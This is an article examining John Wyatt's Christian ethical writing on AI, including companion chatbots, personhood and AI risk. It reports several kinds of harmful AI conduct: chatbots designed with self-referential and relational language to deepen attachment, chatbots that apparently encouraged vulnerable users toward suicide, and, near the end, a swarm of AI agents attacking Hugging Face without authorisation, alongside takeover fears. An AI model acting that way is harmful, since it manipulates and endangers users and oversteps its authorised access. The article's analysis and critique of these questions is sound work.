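The project's main publication was *The Robot Will See You Now*, a collection of essays that Wyatt and the theologian Stephen Williams edited for general readers (2021). The first part looks at AI in history and culture, including science fiction. The second offers theological responses, and the third takes up practical questions. The essays include Noreen Herzfeld's on how the Amish decide which technologies to accept, Nigel Cameron's on jobs, Andrew Graystone's on sex technology, and Nathan Mladin and Williams's on companies that profit from collecting personal data.

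The book includes views other than Wyatt's own. In a chapter that the Faraday Institute published in extracts, the Sri Lankan writer Vinoth Ramachandra explains that in Shinto, a traditional religion of Japan, the difference between natural and artificial things is recognised but not considered important. He thinks this is why the Japanese public has welcomed robots without the fears common in Western fiction. This is awkward for Wyatt, whose main argument in the 2018 lecture relies on the difference between what people beget and what they make.

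Wyatt wrote two of the chapters. "Being Human in a World of Intelligent Machines" argues that machine intelligence has become a "distorting lens" through which people see themselves. His later article, *What does it mean to be human in a world of technology*, explains the distortion. Digital technology deals in information that can be measured and separated from any body, so people who think in its terms tend to undervalue their own bodies. He contrasts this with the Christian belief that God took on a human body in Christ and raised it from the dead.

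In his other chapter, on health and social care, he expects AI to spread through health care worldwide, mostly out of patients' sight. He also discusses mental health chatbots, which people seem willing to tell more intimate things than they would tell another person. George (2022), a computing scholar who reviewed the book for a Christian ethics journal, pointed out that her field would count such openness as successful design. But she noted that ethics committees look for immediate harm to study participants, so they could easily miss a slow change in what society expects of a therapist.

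The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, who sat on the House of Lords committee on AI, was more critical. In his review for the Church Times, Croft (2021) welcomed the book but said that it was "best read backwards". He had once worried about conscious machines, but was now worried about the unregulated AI already in use. He therefore found the first two parts rather speculative and thought that the practical essays at the end, including Wyatt's, were the heart of the book. But he was surprised that Wyatt was not more positive about AI's potential to improve diagnosis and treatment, and to raise standards of care in poorer countries. He also wanted more on bias in automated decisions.

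Wyatt sounded more hopeful about diagnosis two years later. He told his American interviewers that AI would transform the reading of scans and blood tests, and that doctors would be able to consult the latest research during an appointment. He also said the book was already "massively out of date", though he thought the basic issues had not changed.

In a 2023 interview, Wyatt worried about how AI would affect the conversation between doctor and patient. He imagined an AI as a third "person" in the consulting room, talking to both of them and with more knowledge than either. He wasn't sure whether doctors would still need up to twelve years of training if the AI supplied the expertise. But he also warned that AI-generated text can contain hidden biases, and that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for it. That warning is a reason not to shorten the training, because a doctor with less training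 would be less likely to notice when the AI was wrong.

His interviewers mentioned the cardiologist Eric Topol's hope that AI will take over routine work and give doctors more time with their patients. Wyatt doubted it, because new systems so often seem to do the opposite of what their designers intended. He sees a doctor's essential role, above all with dying patients, as being a "wise friend" who knows what it is to suffer and promises not to abandon them. "No machine can ever say that and mean it," he said. Human doctors do not always provide this either, since many have never been seriously ill and hospital staff change shifts. But a doctor can at least make the promise sincerely, and a patient can blame the doctor for breaking it.

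## What does he argue about AI, and how well does it hold up?

Wyatt makes his case about AI companions (chatbots or robots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant) mainly in the paper *Artificial intelligence and simulated relationships* (2019) and his 2024 lecture. "Simulated relationship" is his term for a bond with a machine that imitates a relationship between two people. Both open with the 2013 film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with an AI that he knows only as a voice. By the time of the lecture, OpenAI had launched a model whose voice Wyatt thought was very similar to the one in the film, and the company's head, Sam Altman, had posted the single word "Her".

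Wyatt argues that people can't help seeing minds in machines that behave like humans, and that companies design products to trigger this reaction. He thinks the resulting bonds may crowd out relationships with other people but can never properly replace them, because persons exist in relation to other persons and a machine is not a person. Researchers can test what he says about people's reactions and habits, but his claim about persons depends largely on Christian doctrine.

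### How a machine comes to seem like a person

Wyatt starts from anthropomorphism. Some sights and sounds, such as a face or a voice, make the brain detect a person quickly and automatically. In 2019 he was most interested in eyes and speech. Robot makers usually avoid an exact human likeness, which people find creepy, and aim for something cute and childlike whose gaze suggests that somebody is behind the eyes. He thought speech made an even bigger difference because a chatbot, unlike a dog, appears to tell people what it is thinking.

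Wyatt takes an example from Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology. Miriam, an elderly woman in a care home, was upset after a difficult exchange with her son. She decided that Paro, a robotic baby seal, was sad too, so she stroked and comforted it, and it turned its head and purred. Turkle commented that Miriam felt close to another being but was in fact alone.

By 2024 most of the machines were chatbots, and Wyatt described two kinds of language that strengthen the effect. In self-referential language, the chatbot talks as if it had a human life, for example by mentioning a childhood in Shanghai or complaining that it hasn't slept. In relational language, it talks about its bond with the user. It may call the user its best friend, bring up a band the user once mentioned, or claim to be lonely when the user is away.

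This is the best-supported part of his case, and his own examples show how strong the effect is. One user of the companion app Replika knew "in the back of my mind" that the companion was an AI, and was still happy with it. But Wyatt's description of this as clever programming fits older chatbots better than current ones, which learn from human writing. People often write about their feelings and friendships, so chatbots would produce some of this language even if no designer wanted it. Companies still choose whether to encourage it or train it out, and Wyatt can fairly criticise that choice.

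### The ten-year forecast

In 2019 Wyatt expected conversations with apparently human-like, "emotionally intelligent" AI, from chatbots to humanoid robots, to become commonplace within ten years. Chatbot conversations of this kind became commonplace in about six. Christian Standard's *AI Companions and Christian Faith* (2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once. One in eight adolescents and young adults use chatbots for mental health advice, according to RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025). About 16% of adults use AI companions, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). Baptist Press cites a Wheatley Institute survey in which nearly one in three young men and one in four young women had chatted with a simulated romantic partner.

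Most of these figures count people who have tried a companion, not people who rely on one. Christian Standard blurs this difference when it cites the 72% figure to warn that about three in four teenagers "are now using" companions. Still, Wyatt was right about chatbots, though not about humanoid robots. His forecast was not very daring, since Replika already existed and Alexa could already talk about tens of thousands of topics.

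### Do companions help lonely people or isolate them?

Wyatt's lecture summarises two studies of people who use Replika. Eugenia Kuyda created the app after a close friend died and she trained a chatbot on his text messages. By Wyatt's account, researchers at Cardiff University studied active users on the discussion site Reddit, in a paper called *One is the Loneliest Number*, and found four themes:

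- The app made users feel less alone. A first-time mother with nobody to talk to while her baby slept said it felt like having support.
- It was always available, whereas human friends were busy or didn't answer.
- It had no mind of its own and told users what they wanted to hear. Some liked this because they couldn't hurt it, while others found it boring.
- It could be addictive. One user was "as lonely as before I started" and another thought about going "cold turkey".

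A study like this can show what using the app feels like, but not how common each experience is. People who post about Replika on Reddit probably feel more strongly about it than those who tried it for a week and deleted it.

The other study surveyed about 1,000 students who used Replika. Wyatt reports that 90% of them felt lonely and 40% described themselves as severely affected. More than half reported benefits, and 30 said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from killing themselves.

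Thirty people is about 3% of the sample, and their accounts should be taken seriously. Nobody prompted them, so others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it. But a survey of current users leaves out anyone who gave up on the app because it made things worse, and anyone who died, so it can't show whether the app prevents more suicides than it contributes to. Wyatt mentions cases in which chatbots appear to have encouraged vulnerable people to end their lives. The loneliness figures are also hard to interpret, since the app may make people lonelier or lonely people may be more likely to download it.

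To find out whether AI companions displace human relationships, researchers would need to randomly assign lonely people to a companion or another kind of help, then compare how much time they spent with other people months later. Wyatt cites no such study. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* (2025) reports that a BMJ feature in December 2025 acknowledged that AI might help lonely people but called for studies of what the risks are and how common they are.

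The psychologist Paul Bloom is more hopeful about AI companions. In a New Yorker essay quoted in Nautilus' *What’s Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he wrote that they can be better company than many real people, and that we should consider what they could offer the lonely. In his 2019 paper, Wyatt responds to a version of this view, whose supporters say that there aren't enough carers, therapists and teachers, so a "good enough" machine is better than nothing. Wyatt replies that plenty of people could do the caring, and that the shortage comes partly from how little society pays and respects them.

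That is a good argument about what governments should fund, but it doesn't help someone who is alone tonight. Wyatt notes in his lecture that people have their longest and most intense sessions with Woebot, a therapy chatbot, between 2 and 5 in the morning. Few human therapists are available then, however well society pays them.

### A "persona" without a "person"

Even if an AI companion made people less lonely without displacing anyone else in their lives, Wyatt would still think something was missing. He explains what in the central part of his lecture.

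He begins with the Latin word *persona*, which meant a mask or a public role. In his account, the ancient world had no developed idea of a person behind the mask until early Greek theologians tried to describe the Trinity, the Christian belief that one God exists as Father, Son and Holy Spirit. They used an existing Greek word, *hypostasis*, for each of the three. They also held that relations make the three who they are, since a father is only a father if he has a child. Wyatt concludes that human beings, made in God's image, are also persons through their relations.

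He then draws on two modern thinkers, Martin Buber and the Protestant theologian Karl Barth. Buber, whose contrast between "it" and "you" Wyatt had used in 2018, held that relation comes first, and that a child longs for a "you" before learning to treat anything as an "it". Barth wrote that human existence is "being in encounter" and listed four marks of it: people look each other in the eye, speak and listen to each other, help each other, and do so gladly.

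Wyatt grants that an AI companion can imitate all four, but he argues that this makes it a "persona" without a "person", a mask with nobody behind it. He also calls it a parody of the Holy Spirit, whom Christians know as a comforter who is always present.

In 2019 he had relied more on the body, writing that machines do not share our flesh and so can never enter into genuine human relationships. This can't be the whole explanation, because Christians believe they have a real relationship with God the Father, who has no body. Wyatt could answer that God came to meet people in the flesh as Christ. But then the body matters because God chose to meet human beings that way, which doesn't show that every genuine relationship needs one.

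Wyatt also argues, without relying on the Trinity, that if relationships exist to give us pleasant feelings, a machine that gives us those feelings is an adequate substitute. He suspects that many young developers see relationships this way. He prefers the view in a prayer associated with Francis of Assisi, in which the speaker asks to console rather than to be consoled. A companion app has no needs, so its user never has to put up with a friend's bad mood or visit a friend in hospital. Miriam did try to console her robot, but nobody received the comfort. A non-believer can agree that this is a loss, and also that some people would put up with it to avoid having no company at all.

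### Baudrillard's four stages

Wyatt uses the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard to describe how an imitation can become detached from what it imitates. Baudrillard opened *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981) with a quotation that he said came from the biblical book of Ecclesiastes, although it isn't there. Wyatt takes the false quotation to illustrate the book's point that a convincing copy no longer needs an original. Baudrillard divided this detachment into four stages, which Wyatt illustrated in an essay, *Simulacra and simulation* (2020), and again in the lecture with different examples.

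| Stage | Wyatt's example in 2020 | Wyatt's example in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The image reflects something real | An online profile that is true to its owner and leads to a real relationship | None |
| The image hides and damages something real | A scammer who poses as a friend or lover | A companion app that may make it harder to form friendships |
| The image hides the absence of anything real | A chatbot that seems to care | Replika, for users who found it a solution to loneliness |
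| The image has no connection with reality | Facebook bots that negotiated with each other | Two AI podcast hosts who "discover" that they are not human |

Wyatt puts Replika at the third stage on the grounds that it hid the absence of a human being. But the users in the Cardiff study knew that it was an AI, and some were glad it was, so the app didn't hide this from them. The second stage fits his worry better, because someone can know that a companion is artificial and still lose the patience that human friends require. It would take research to show whether this happens, since Baudrillard's labels ("maleficence" for the second stage, "sorcery" for the third) aren't evidence either way.

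Wyatt means his own language about evil more literally. In his 2019 paper he points out that the Hebrew word for the image of God, *selem*, is also a word for an idol. An idol is empty but can still take hold of the people who worship it, and he sees a parallel in machines that people make in their own image. He also suspects a "spiritually malign element" when companies imitate the human face and voice for profit. Yet film studios have done that for a century. Unlike a film, a companion app answers one particular person and remembers what they told it, which is a good reason to worry about manipulation even for readers who don't believe in evil spirits.

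### Can anyone know that nobody is there?

In 2019 Wyatt wrote flatly that a talking machine has no subjective experience, desires or intentions. By 2024 he had changed his position, saying in a lecture that if a machine behaved in every way as though it were self-aware, "we can never know" whether it was. Yet in the same lecture he denied that there is a person behind the mask. He does not discuss how the two statements fit together.

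They are compatible if being a person does not depend on being conscious. Wyatt already believes this about human beings, since he considers a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who shows no sign of awareness, to be fully a person. He could also say that a conscious machine would not be a person, because God did not make it in his image.

Wyatt mentions philosophers and lawyers who want to protect any AI that appears to be conscious, but his response is about personhood and doesn't address suffering. Most people think it is wrong to torment a dog, whether or not the dog is a person. If we can never know whether a machine is conscious, we also can't be sure that it doesn't suffer, so the case for caution still stands.

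The change also weakens his earlier claim that no machine could sincerely promise to stay with a dying patient. He would have to know that the machine has no inner life to be certain of that. On his later view, he can say only that we have no good reason to believe the promise, though this may be enough to advise a patient not to rely on it.

"Never" may be too strong as well, because behaviour isn't the only possible evidence. We believe other people and animals are conscious partly because their brains resemble our own. Researchers can also look inside an AI system, although they don't agree on what would count as a sign of consciousness.

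Other Christian thinkers also disagree about this. Cardinal Czerny (2026), a senior Vatican official, treats AI consciousness as a serious philosophical question, open to different interpretations. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel says AI cannot become conscious in the way humans are, according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*.

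### What about a newborn who cannot converse?

Barth's four marks create another difficulty, which Wyatt does not raise, though his career in newborn intensive care makes it hard to avoid. A baby born at 23 weeks can't speak, can't help anyone and often can't yet open its eyes, while a good chatbot can imitate all four marks. A test of personhood based on them would therefore count the chatbot as a person but not the baby, the opposite of what Wyatt believes.

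His theology allows an answer, because God can begin the relation. God knows and loves the baby before it can respond, so the baby is already in relation to God and already a person. Buber's idea that children are born with a readiness for a "you" helps a little, since newborns begin to reach towards other people long before they can talk. But a readiness is an ability, and a baby with a severe brain injury may lack it, so Wyatt would still need to rely on God's relation to that baby.

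On this answer, Barth's marks describe human life when it goes well but do not decide who counts as a person. The baby is a person, and the chatbot is not, because they stand in different relations to God, and nothing either of them does could show this. The answer is consistent, but it means that much of the lecture's account of encounter is not needed to settle who is a person.

### What he wants done

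Wyatt does not want Christians to reject AI. He said in 2023 that technology leans towards evil because fallen human beings use it to gain power, but that it can be "redeemed" and put to good use. He ended his lecture with four proposals:

1. Expose the "evil and idolatrous tendencies" of AI companions, above all to young people who have had smartphones since their early teens.
2. Find practical ways to make companions less addictive and less dehumanising. He compares this with giving clean needles to drug addicts.
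3. Distinguish therapeutic uses, such as help for people with mental health problems or autism, from uses that replace normal human relationships.
4. Teach what the Bible says about persons, friendship and community.

The last proposal continues a theme from *Transforming Friendship*, which he had published the year before, in 2023. In the lecture he complained that the word "friend" had come to mean almost nothing, whereas in the Bible Jesus tells his disciples that they are no longer servants but friends.

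The line between therapy and replacement is the most useful of these ideas and the hardest to apply. In the student survey, some users saw Replika as a friend and others as a therapist, so a regulator can't simply sort products into two groups. It might work better to look at how users change over time. Therapy should leave people more able to cope without it and to deal with others, so a companion that its users need more each month is probably failing as therapy.

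Some Christians who work on AI already accept this kind of exception. Evangelical Focus' *Artificial Intelligence is not just another resource* (2026) describes a guide published that year by the AI Christian Partnership, a group of British technology experts. The group warned churches about "pseudo-relationships" with AI, but noted that AI companions in some regulated settings were significantly reducing loneliness among elderly people.

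Wyatt had said more about the law in 2019. He wanted regulation and criminal penalties for some uses of sex robots, to protect children and to stop adults from acting out violence on machines that plead for mercy. He also discussed the "Turing Red Flag", a proposal by the computing professor Toby Walsh that designers must prevent people from mistaking an AI for a human. A chatbot might have to remind users in every conversation that it is a simulation. This would help against fraud but do less for Replika's users, who already know they are talking to an AI. If anthropomorphism is as automatic as Wyatt says, a reminder won't stop it.

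Age limits are a blunter tool, but they don't depend on users resisting their own instincts. Blashki (2025) reports in *We built AI friends but forgot the safeguards* that one popular AI companion company decided to bar under-18s from open-ended chats from 25 November 2025.

### The AI race and human extinction

In the lecture Wyatt compared the race to build superintelligent AI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He said both involved hiring the best scientists, giving them the best computers and an almost unlimited budget, and setting them a single problem. He thought the AI race was mainly driven by market forces, "a toxic combination of greed and fear", though he also mentioned the American military.

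To show how much power the companies have, he compared the stock market value of six of them, about $15 trillion, with the US gross domestic product of about $28 trillion. This makes them look larger than they are, because market value is what investors would pay to own the companies, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. In one respect, the AI race may also be harder to control than the Manhattan Project, to which he compared it. The Manhattan Project was a secret programme under one government, which could have stopped it with an order, whereas several rival companies are building AI, and if one stops, the others can carry on.

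Despite the comparison with the bomb, Wyatt doesn't expect a catastrophe on that scale. In a 2023 interview he said that science fiction had shaped the fear of machines taking over. People in Silicon Valley grew up on stories about intelligent machines, he said, and are now trying to make those stories come true while remembering that they nearly always end badly. This may explain why some technologists are afraid, but it doesn't show that their fear is unjustified.

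He has since written about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in *AI: A new front in the spiritual battle?* (2026). That September, the Christian newspaper Evangelicals Now asked him and others for their views after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In the resulting article, *AI takeover* (2026), Wyatt said that human extinction "seems overblown", but that there was little doubt AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of "unscrupulous and evil-intentioned human beings".

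In the quoted remark, Wyatt gives no reason for doubting extinction. He also focuses mainly on bad people using AI, while the warnings he was responding to were mainly about people losing control of it. In July a swarm of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, without authorisation. Wyatt's view that technology amplifies human evil explains why someone might misuse an AI system, but it is less useful for explaining why a system might do harm that nobody intended.
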